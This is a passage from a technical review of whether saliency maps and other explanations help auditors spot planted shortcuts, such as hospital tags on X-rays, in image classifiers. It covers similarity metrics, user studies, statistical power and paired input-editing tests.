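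In their experiments, they trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, such as credit applications, and ten on each of three sets of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, then checked whether the output was most sensitive to the features with large attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near the example, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On the images, all five methods performed close to chance.

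The image results undermine an audit less than they seem to, because each "feature" was a single pixel. A person looking at a map of a hand X-ray sees hundreds of pixels over the tag at once and doesn't need to know which one matters most. Whether a map can reveal an object of that size is a separate question, which planted shortcuts test more directly.

### Maps from networks with planted shortcuts

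Adebayo and colleagues planted three spurious features in hand X-rays, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten breeds of dog. The features were the hospital tag, vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They used the switching test described earlier to class networks as defective or normal, and trained five of each.

To compare maps, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They made three main comparisons:

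- Known shortcut. How closely does a defective network's map of a tagged film match an ideal map that highlights only the tag? A high value is good.
- Unknown shortcut. How similar are the maps of a defective and a normal network on films without the tag? This represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at films that lack it. A high value is bad, because the defective network then looks normal.
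- False alarm. How similar are the maps of a normal and a defective network on tagged films? A high value is again bad, because the normal network then looks defective. In a variant of this measure, they compared the normal network's map with the ideal map of the tag.

The table gives the average similarities for hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
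|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: unknown shortcut | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: normal network against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known shortcut | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: unknown shortcut | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

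The first row suggests that all four methods find a tag when a network relies on it. But in the fourth row, networks that ignore the tag also produce maps quite similar to the ideal one. A bright tag is evidence of a shortcut only to the extent that the tag is brighter, or stands out more, when the network uses it than when it doesn't. Subtracting the fourth row from the first roughly measures this difference, which is small for all three tasks.

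| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Dog breeds | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

For gradient maps of dogs, the networks that ignored the tag matched the tag-only map slightly better on average than those that relied on it. One possible reason is that the early layers of almost any image network respond to sharp edges, which a tag has. An auditor who sees a bright tag on a single map could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that the network relies on it. The averages don't show how much the maps of individual networks in the two groups overlap, so they can't be converted into a sensitivity and a specificity.

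The stripes gave results similar to the tag's. The blur was much harder to find, even though the researchers knew where to look, and the maps of defective networks barely resembled an ideal map of the blurred area. An appendix table is not entirely consistent with this finding. It gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for hand X-rays on what appears to be the same measure, and the paper does not explain the difference.

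Adebayo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can confirm that a model relies on a visible feature if the auditor already suspects that feature. The auditor has to produce the map for an image that contains the feature and for the class that the feature predicts. A map for an untagged film, or for a tagged film's "late puberty" score, may reveal nothing.

### The blinded study

The same researchers also tested whether explanations changed people's verdicts. The same 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely not fit to recommend) to 5 (definitely fit). Half of the conditions, assigned at random, included a warning about possible spurious features.

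Participants saw either SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced an answer, or only the classifier's predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as floppy ears or a tag, that someone has defined with example images. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal, no warning | Defective, no warning | Normal, warning | Defective, warning |
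|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation brought the median below 3, the neutral score, so none led people to reject the defective classifier. With a warning, only TCAV brought the median below 3, and TCAV can reveal a tag only if someone thinks to test for one.

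The maps may still have had some effect. Participants who saw them gave the defective classifier a median rating one point lower than the normal one, with or without a warning. Among participants who got no warning, ratings of the defective classifier also differed significantly between those who saw maps and those who saw only predictions. But a one-point difference between medians is weak evidence, because participants who got a warning and saw only predictions rated the defective classifier a point higher than the normal one.

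### How similar are the maps of two normal networks?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to reveal an unknown shortcut, but their comparison for unknown shortcuts lacks a baseline. On untagged hand X-rays, the maps of defective and normal networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is "weak" on the researchers' own scale. Taken at face value, the defective networks' maps looked quite different from the normal ones, which should help an auditor.

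Both readings depend on how similar the maps of two normal networks would be. If those maps also scored about 0.37, an auditor could not use them to tell a defective network from a normal one. If they scored 0.80, the defective network would stand out, at least to an auditor who had a normal network for comparison. The researchers had five networks of each kind, so they could have compared 10 pairs of normal networks with 25 mixed pairs, but they do not report this comparison.

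Other studies have compared networks that differ only in ways that should not matter, and their results vary widely. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) compared three skin-lesion classifiers with identical AUCs of 85% and found that SSIM between their maps varied by 20% on average. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) reports that maps from two independently trained networks of the same design differed considerably with every method tried.

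*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared saliency maps from glaucoma classifiers that had the same design but were trained on different parts of one dataset of eye photographs. For two of the four designs, the median correlation between the maps was generally between 0 and 0.25. If hand classifiers vary that much, a similarity of 0.37 between the maps of a normal and a defective one is unremarkable.

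The problem persists in more recent work. In 2025, *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* compared chest X-ray classifiers across five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. The overlap between the classifiers' saliency maps and the regions experts marked varied substantially from run to run.

Saliency maps can differ without being wrong. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) notes that two networks with similar accuracy need not have the same explanation. One hand classifier may rely more on the wrist and another more on the fingers. But an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut has to distinguish it from this harmless variation, which acts as noise in the test.

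### Why the similarity scores are hard to interpret

The index itself adds to the difficulty. For two patches A and B, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The two constants prevent division by zero. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the second fraction is close to zero, provided the variances are much larger than C₂. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) uses this to prove that random noise gives the lowest possible expected similarity in absolute terms. A method that produced only random noise would therefore seem excellent at distinguishing defective networks from normal ones.

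Rescaling can also make unrelated maps score as similar. A common choice of C₂ is 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. If two unrelated maps have the same mean and each has a standard deviation of 0.2, their similarity is about 0.01. Rescaling the same maps to a standard deviation of 0.001 makes the constants dominate and raises the similarity to about 0.998.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) applied the measures by Adebayo and colleagues to two sets of artificial saliency maps. One set contained ideal maps, which highlighted the planted stripe for defective networks and the genuine shape for normal ones, and the other contained pure noise. On the measure for unknown shortcuts, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996, so the measure hardly distinguished a perfect method from a worthless one. Scaling may be the reason, since Adebayo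 and colleagues found a similarity of less than 0.00023 between two random images.

Blurring the maps also changes their similarity scores. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) compared networks trained on separate halves of a million photographs and found that smoothing made their gradient maps more similar. Labels such as "weak" or "high" similarity therefore mean little unless the researchers also report the similarity between maps from two normal networks, scaled and smoothed in the same way.

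### Training a classifier to read the maps

Cardozo and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids these problems. They train a second classifier to distinguish saliency maps of defective networks from those of normal ones. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on maps from networks not used in its training. Guessing would score 50%, and pure noise scored 51%.

They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in pictures of simple shapes from two datasets. For each planted feature, they trained 100 defective and 100 normal networks, used 70 of each to train the second classifier, and tested it on the other 30 of each. They computed the saliency maps with Integrated Gradients. The table gives the range of accuracies across the three planted features.

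| Images used for the maps | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (rendered scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Class with the shortcut, planted feature present | 87–96% | 99–100% |
| Class with the shortcut, planted feature absent | 84–90% | 99–100% |
| Other classes, planted feature present | 68–92% | 98–100% |
| Other classes, planted feature absent | 59–69% | 98–100% |

The maps clearly contained information about the shortcut, even when the images lacked the planted feature. With equal numbers of defective and normal networks, an overall accuracy of 80% means that sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1.6. Under the impossibility theorem, this sum can be at most 1 for the same method. The two results are compatible because the theorem covers the worst possible model, while the second classifier was applied only to networks trained in similar ways.

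These results also show why average similarity is a poor guide to whether maps can be told apart. For the planted square in 3dshapes, maps from defective and normal networks had a similarity of 0.83 on images without the square, which is high by the scale above, yet the second classifier told them apart every time. A trained classifier needs only a small but consistent difference, even if most of the map is the same.

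This result does not show that an auditor could have found the shortcuts. The second classifier learned from 70 networks known to have the same shortcut as the ones in the test, and an auditor who doesn't know about the hospital tag cannot train such networks. The high accuracy on unrelated images is puzzling, because an ideal map would contain no clue there, and the artificial ideal maps scored only 49%. Perhaps learning a shortcut changes how a network processes everything else, but any other consistent difference between the training of the two groups would also help the second classifier.

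Cardozo and colleagues note that people could see no obvious sign of a defect in many of these maps. Their study therefore offers little help to someone reading a map by eye, although it gives more reason than Adebayo and colleagues' work to think that the maps contain evidence of a shortcut, at least for toy pictures.

### Whether a better map means a better model

Another way to test maps is to compare them with the regions that experts consider relevant. If hand classifiers whose maps highlight the bones work better at new hospitals than those whose maps highlight other areas, a map could warn of a shortcut without anyone knowing what the shortcut is. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) initially believed this but came to doubt it, as they report in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

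In one experiment, they trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays taken from the front or the back. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and in the test data most came from the other. A network that used the view as a shortcut would therefore do worse than chance on the test. They then tried several training methods that use experts' markings of the relevant regions to discourage a network from relying on the rest of the image.

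They selected the brightest pixels of each map, as many as the expert had marked. They then measured overlap by dividing the area covered by both the selected pixels and the expert's marks by the area covered by either. The table gives averages for gradient maps over ten training runs.

| Training | AUC on the test | Overlap with experts' regions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, view unrelated to disease | 0.76 | 0.17 |
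| Ordinary, view linked to disease | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Linked, with a penalty on gradients outside the region | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Linked, with everything outside the region scrambled | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Linked, with a second network enforcing similar internal features with and without scrambling | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Linked, with a direct penalty on differences between those features | 0.68 | 0.08 |

Among the networks exposed to the shortcut, the one with the best maps did no better than guessing. The network that generalised best had slightly worse maps than the one that relied on the view.

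Results for enlarged hearts were more mixed. The researchers linked this disease to the hospital, and ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.70 and an overlap of 0.40. Of the two penalties in the table, the first raised the AUC to 0.74 and the overlap to 0.57, and the second raised them to 0.73 and 0.62. Scrambling the outer part of the films gave the highest AUC, 0.77, but an overlap of only 0.38.

Saliency maps gave a clear false alarm on their artificial dataset. The task was to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two, and a marker in the corner of the training pictures indicated the answer. One network was trained on pictures in which everything but the crosses was scrambled, so it could not learn the marker. It did well even when the marker was misleading, but its saliency maps still highlighted the marker.

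Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. A network can use the lungs and still rely on their contrast or texture, which may differ between hospitals and views. This fits the result for blur, where maps were least useful. They also caution that their datasets were small and the shortcuts very strong.

Their figures also give some support for maps. With ordinary training, overlap was lower in networks exposed to a shortcut than in unexposed ones, at 0.10 against 0.17 for pneumonia and 0.40 against 0.48 for enlarged hearts. Each gap is more than twice the standard deviation between training runs, though the shortcut may not explain all of it, because the test images also differed. Overlap might still help distinguish exposed from unexposed networks after ordinary training, even though it fails when a training method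 acts on the maps. An auditor would need sound networks for comparison, because an overlap of 0.17 is hard to interpret alone.

### Maps compared with radiologists' markings

Overlap scores are usually judged against how well one expert's markings match another's. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) measured this agreement for ten findings. Two radiologists marked where each finding was, and a separate group of radiologists independently marked the same X-rays. The researchers compared both the second group's markings and the maps from seven saliency methods with the first group's markings.

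Grad-CAM was usually the best method. It produces a coarse map by combining the activity patterns in a late layer of the network, giving more weight to those that raise the class score. The comparison included only films on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so the network's diagnostic errors did not count against the maps.

In the July 2022 version of the paper, Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference markings was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's (95% interval from 18.1% to 35.0%). Grad-CAM was 29.4% worse on a more lenient measure, which checks only whether the single most important point lies inside the marked region. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76.2% worse.

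If Grad-CAM has trouble locating a small lesion that the network has correctly detected, it may also have trouble locating spurious features such as hospital tags, wires and image borders, which are often small or thin too.

Grad-CAM matched the reference better than the radiologists did on two findings, and its overlap was 56.1% higher for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). Agreement between experts is not a noise ceiling, so the results for the ten findings show how Grad-CAM compares with the radiologists but not how close it comes to the best possible map.

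Support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, are the most striking case. The network detected them with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point on its map lay inside the marked region only 35.7% of the time. The network may have used something else that tends to accompany these devices, such as the look of films taken at the bedside of very sick patients. Or it may have used the devices themselves, and Grad-CAM's coarse map missed the thin tubes. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the problem lies in the network or the map. An auditor with a single map has the same difficulty, and can resolve it only by changing the image and checking whether the network's output changes.

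## Whether people who read saliency maps reject defective models

A saliency map that contains evidence of a shortcut helps an auditor only if the reader notices the evidence and acts on it. The map can be misleading, and the reader can misjudge it. Suppose the maps look suspicious for 90% of defective classifiers and 20% of sound ones, and readers correctly report whether a map looks suspicious 80% of the time. Readers will then flag 74% of the defective classifiers (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 32% of the sound ones. Their errors shrink the gap between the two groups from 70 percentage points to 42, as errors do in other yes/no judgments.

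The best-known experiments on people who read saliency maps date from 2020 to 2023 and used small image networks. They are outdated as evidence about current models, but they are still informative about how people read the maps.

### Ratings of a network with planted backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to recognise ten dog breeds from photographs in which they had pasted a different background behind each breed, such as a canyon behind every beagle. They asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells such networks. The testers saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with the network's answers and saliency maps, and rated whether the network was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the average ratings.

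| Maps shown | Normal network | Network with planted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the first two kinds of map, ratings of the defective network were 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than those of the normal network. With Integrated Gradients, they were slightly higher. For all three kinds, most testers of the defective network said the map had not highlighted what they expected, so many of them noticed the problem but did not firmly reject the network.

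The paper concludes that people rely mainly on a model's predictions, but this fits its other defective networks better than the one with planted backgrounds. The others included a network trained on random labels and one with its last layer reset, and testers rejected them because the networks named the wrong breeds. The network with planted backgrounds was tested on photographs with the same backgrounds, so its predictions probably revealed little about its defect.

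Every tester saw maps, so the study can't show how people would have rated the networks without them. The odd backgrounds alone might have made people suspicious, although they did not lower the ratings of people who saw Integrated Gradients. The later blinded study of 200 people included a group that saw only predictions, and it found only weak evidence that maps helped.

In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that testers could apparently give only one reason for each verdict. Testers who noticed both a wrong breed name and an odd map may have chosen the name because it is more obvious. The reviewer suggested allowing several reasons or using only photographs that the network classified correctly. Another reviewer found the user study not thorough enough, because the verdicts could depend on what testers knew about machine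 learning and the training data, and on how many examples they saw.

Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on predictions when they know nothing about the task. Most people can tell a pug from a Saint Bernard, but few could tell that a classifier has put a hand X-ray in the wrong age band.

### Predicting and checking a network's answers

An auditor also needs to anticipate when a model will fail. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the network's results on 12 similar ones. Half also saw saliency maps of those 12 examples, made by passing the network's output score back through its layers to the pixels.

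People who saw maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who did not (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one prediction out of 14. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so someone who always predicted that it would do so would have scored 71%, though participants had no way of knowing this.

With or without maps, participants were worse than chance at predicting the network's mistakes. They were right 46.9% of the time when it falsely detected an animal and 36.7% of the time when it missed one. They expected it to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in 42.9%.

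The maps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought influenced the network. Among people with maps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 54.6% among people without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background and colours. Maps could therefore draw attention away from shortcuts that have no particular location, such as the contrast of an X-ray.

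In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) studied a simpler decision. They showed 320 lay people photographs with a network's label and confidence score, and asked whether each label was right. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had slightly altered the photographs to fool the network. Some groups also saw a saliency map or the three most similar training photographs with the same label. One type of map came from separate software that marks the most eye-catching object without using the network.

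| Shown with the confidence score | Accuracy, 1,000 kinds of object | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map (finds the pixels that best support the label) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

People shown Grad-CAM maps did about as well as people shown maps unrelated to the network, so they seem to have learned little about the network from Grad-CAM. For dog breeds, Nguyen and colleagues report, using a rank test, that people were significantly less accurate with Extremal Perturbation maps than with confidence scores alone. A t-test on the published averages, assuming 30 people per group, gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the harm is less certain than the reported result suggests.

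Maps appeared more helpful when the researchers reweighted the results for unaltered photographs of objects to match how often each kind occurs in the original dataset. Accuracy was then up to 88.8% with maps, compared with 84.8% with confidence scores alone. But people who saw Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation maps also tended to accept more labels, which raises accuracy when most labels are right. This tendency would be a handicap in an audit, where the aim is to find faults.

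### A fault in the map or a fault in the reading

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) included an "oracle" map, drawn by rules that made it reveal the answer. Including it can show whether people do badly because of the map or because of how they read it. If people succeed with the oracle but fail with a real map, the problem is the real map. If they fail with both, the problem is in the reading or in how the study taught people to read. In the example at the start of this section, an oracle would raise the maps' gap from 70 points to 100, and all the remaining loss would come from the reader.

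The study used two networks, one that detected trains and buses and another, trained on wrong labels, that detected cars, vans and trucks. Participants with machine-learning experience saw 32 examples and then chose which network was more likely to be right on each of 12 photographs. They also answered three questions about which network to deploy. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a network's answer.

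In the first task, the oracle highlighted a vehicle if the network reported a train or bus and the photograph contained one. If the network reported neither, the oracle highlighted some other object. When both networks gave the same answer, the more confident network got the brighter map.

| Maps shown | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
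| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group differed significantly from the group without maps after a correction for six comparisons. The group closest to a significant difference saw SmoothGrad throughout the first task and did worse than the group without maps (p = 0.010, against a threshold of 0.0083).

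Someone who had worked out the oracle's rules could answer all 12 questions about single photographs correctly and guess the other three, for an average score of 90%. The group that saw the oracle throughout scored 75.6%, and the upper end of the 95% interval was 84.5%, so these readers did not get everything they could from a map that contained the answer. Nobody had told them the rules, and their descriptions of what the highlighting meant varied widely. Im and colleagues suggest that people may need more examples.

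The maps also seem to have distracted people from a simple pattern. In the blur task, the network never changed its answer if it had originally reported no train or bus. Five of the six people without maps described this pattern, but only 3 of the 24 who saw real maps and 4 of the 12 who saw the oracle did. A difference as large as that between the first two groups would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002, Fisher's exact test), though this is one of several comparisons a reader could pick from the data.

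### What the studies could have detected

The earlier sample-size formulas also work in reverse. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people whose scores have a standard deviation of SD, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level is about

(1.960 + 0.842) × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested 32 people with maps and 32 without. The standard deviation was about 10.9 points, so the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was 7.6 points. The table repeats this calculation for other comparisons. The calculation for Im and colleagues treats every answer as independent and uses their stricter threshold, which raises the critical value from 1.960 to 2.638.

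| Comparison | People per group | Observed difference (points) | Detectable with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alqaraawi and colleagues: maps against none | 32 and 32 | +5.6 | 7.6 |
| Nguyen and colleagues: Grad-CAM against none, objects | at least 30 each | +0.1 | 5.9 |
| Nguyen and colleagues: Grad-CAM against none, dogs | at least 30 each | −1.2 | 7.5 |
| Im and colleagues: oracle against none, choosing a network | 6 and 6 | +7.8 | 21 |
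| Im and colleagues: oracle against none, blur | 6 and 6 | +11.2 | 26 |

Nguyen and colleagues' results for photographs of objects are evidence that Grad-CAM helps lay people little. With 30 people per group, the 95% interval for Grad-CAM's effect runs from about −4 to +4 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. For dogs, the interval runs from about −6 to +4 points.

The oracle result, by contrast, leaves open whether a perfect map helps. In the first task, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the oracle raised accuracy from 68% to at least 89%. Even that is optimistic, because each person's answers are correlated. With a correlation of only 0.05, accuracy would have to reach about 93%. Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect very small improvements, but it was also too small to reliably detect quite large ones.

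The positive result from Alqaraawi and colleagues is also fragile. If the true benefit were 5.6 points, a study of that size would detect it only about half the time. The 95% interval runs from just above zero to about 11 points. Only a difference of at least 5.4 points could have been significant, so the estimate may well be too high.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 experts. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who used similar training photographs averaged 76.7%. The paper reports this difference as significant, but a t-test that allows for the groups' unequal spread gives a p-value of about 0.09. The true difference would have to be about 12 points for the test to have 80% power. No experts worked without explanations, so the comparison doesn't show whether Grad-CAM helped or harmed them.

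Studies in this field often used small samples without stating a justification. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 111 of 126 quantitative user studies reported no power analysis.

### Why readers miss what a map shows

Experiments with highlighted text show that people misread even simple maps in predictable ways. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, coloured the words of short reviews at random, with deeper red supposedly meaning greater importance to a model. Fifty crowd workers each saw 150 sentences and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each had been to the model. Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, but workers tended to rate short words as less important than their colour implied, and strongly positive or negative words as more important.

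Word length affected ratings again in a German study with 25 people, and in a third study where the colours came from Integrated Gradients. An effect of emotional words appeared only in the first study, although participants in the German study also mixed their own judgments with the model's in their comments. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because they didn't see why a full stop would matter.

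This kind of misreading is a serious problem for an audit because a spurious feature, by definition, shouldn't matter. A reader who discounts implausible highlights will discount the evidence of a shortcut, and other readers will probably make the same error. Schuff and colleagues found that replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to offset expected misreadings reduced how much ratings drifted as people saw more sentences.

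People may also fail to look for shortcuts. For *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) interviewed practitioners about how they look for faults in image models, then built a tool that combined saliency maps with text summaries of the features a model used. They watched 18 practitioners use it for an hour each on a bird classifier with planted faults. One fault was that every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training photograph did.

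On average, participants found 3.5 faults together with a suitable remedy. But they concentrated on birds that the classifier got wrong, and considered faults hidden behind correct answers only when the researchers prompted them or they came across one by accident. Some assumed that whatever a map highlighted on a correctly classified photograph must be a relevant feature. Others formed a theory from a few photographs and didn't test it further.

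Concentrating on wrong answers leads people to overlook a shortcut before the data change, when it would be easiest to fix. The average of 3.5 does not measure how much the explanations helped, because the study had no comparison group without the tool and the count excludes three experienced participants whose way of working did not fit it.

### Studies since 2024

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, is more favourable to saliency maps. It concludes that their value depends on the task, and that they help people detect a model's biases because this requires knowing where the model is attending. This is compatible with the lower ratings people gave the network with planted backgrounds when they saw gradient and SmoothGrad maps. The poor results for checking single labels may therefore not carry over to an audit for a visible shortcut.

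Medical studies have found that explanations help doctors slightly or not at all, although these studies measure diagnostic accuracy rather than whether doctors reject a faulty model. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), 116 clinicians were not significantly more accurate with AI predictions and explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.34). A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), found that accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). It rose for 34 of the dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

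The two results do not clearly conflict. If the clinicians' changes in accuracy varied as much in the first study as in the second, the first study would have had 80% power to detect a gain of about 2.5 points, and its 95% interval would extend to about 2.6 points.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it reviewed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% when SmoothGrad maps were added to the predictions. The gain from adding the maps was not significant.

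Much of the newer research is about written explanations from language models, and it mostly measures whether people accept a single answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not the model was right. But in a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with showing none, and participants often used the accompanying evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

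Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, found that teaching people where a language model tends to fail helped them anticipate its errors but did not improve the joint accuracy of person and model. An audit that measured only joint accuracy would have missed the benefit.

Group sizes are still modest. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment that assigned physicians to groups of 24, 24, 30 and 23. A comparison of any two groups has 80% power only if the true difference is large, roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more.

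More participants do not help if they all judge the same few items. For *DEXTER* (2025), researchers trained a classifier both with and without gender bias, and 100 crowd workers rated how well automatically written reports reflected whether the bias was present. This is closer to a shortcut audit than most recent work, but the workers rated only four reports, too few to show how well readers would do with reports on other classifiers.

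A language model's written reasoning can mislead readers much as a saliency map can. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which earlier step in such a text had influenced a later one, and determined the correct answers by measuring the effects of changing the text. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where they largely agreed, the majority vote was right only 42% of the time.

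## Audits that change the input or pool evidence across a dataset

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested which steps in a model's reasoning mattered by changing the text and measuring what happened. An auditor can test a suspected shortcut the same way, by changing only that feature and checking whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude from their impossibility theorem that, once the question is precise, running a model repeatedly on altered inputs can answer it better than many saliency methods.

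Editing the input avoids most of the problems that noisy ratings cause. The auditor of the hand classifier adds the tag to a film or removes it, so nobody has to rate how conspicuous the tag is, and no rating error flattens the slope. Both copies of a film show the same bones, so nobody has to rate bone maturity either, and a noisy control can't leave residual confounding. The outcome variable is the classifier's output, which software records exactly.

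Comparing two copies of a film that differ only in the tag can greatly reduce the number of films an auditor needs. In an earlier example, the classifier's score was bone maturity plus 0.2 times the tag's conspicuousness, plus other variation. An auditor who could only observe films needed about 390 of them with exact measurements, or 900 with hurried ratings. If the other variation comes from elsewhere in the film, it is the same in both copies and cancels. Making the tag one standard deviation more conspicuous raises the score by exactly 0.2 on every film, so a single pair would reveal the effect. Real classifiers are less regular, and an auditor still needs many films to learn how often the tag changes an answer.

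### A paired test of the hospital tag

Suppose the auditor takes 200 untagged films, makes a copy of each with the tag pasted in, and runs the classifier on both versions.

| | With the tag: pre-puberty | With the tag: another band |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tag: pre-puberty | 34 | 6 |
| Without the tag: another band | 24 | 136 |

The tag changed the answer on 30 films, moving 24 into the pre-puberty band and 6 out of it. McNemar's test uses only these 30. If the tag had no tendency to push answers either way, each changed film would be equally likely to move in or out, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

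(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 10.8

which gives a p-value of about 0.001. The tag raises the share of pre-puberty answers by 9 percentage points, from 20% to 29%, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 14 points. If the two rows of answers had come from different sets of 200 films, the same 9 points would have given a p-value of only 0.04.

The test counts changes in the answer, regardless of correctness, so it needs no age labels. In the earlier calculation for paired films, raters' mistakes about correctness raised the number of films needed from 92 to 190. Counting switches to "pre-puberty" avoids that increase.

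Most classifiers always produce the same output for the same film, so each of the 30 changes shows that the pasted patch affected the output. But any patch might have an effect by covering part of the film or adding a sharp edge. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with a placebo, such as a blank patch of the same size in the same place, and compare the results.

### Proposing and testing shortcuts in text

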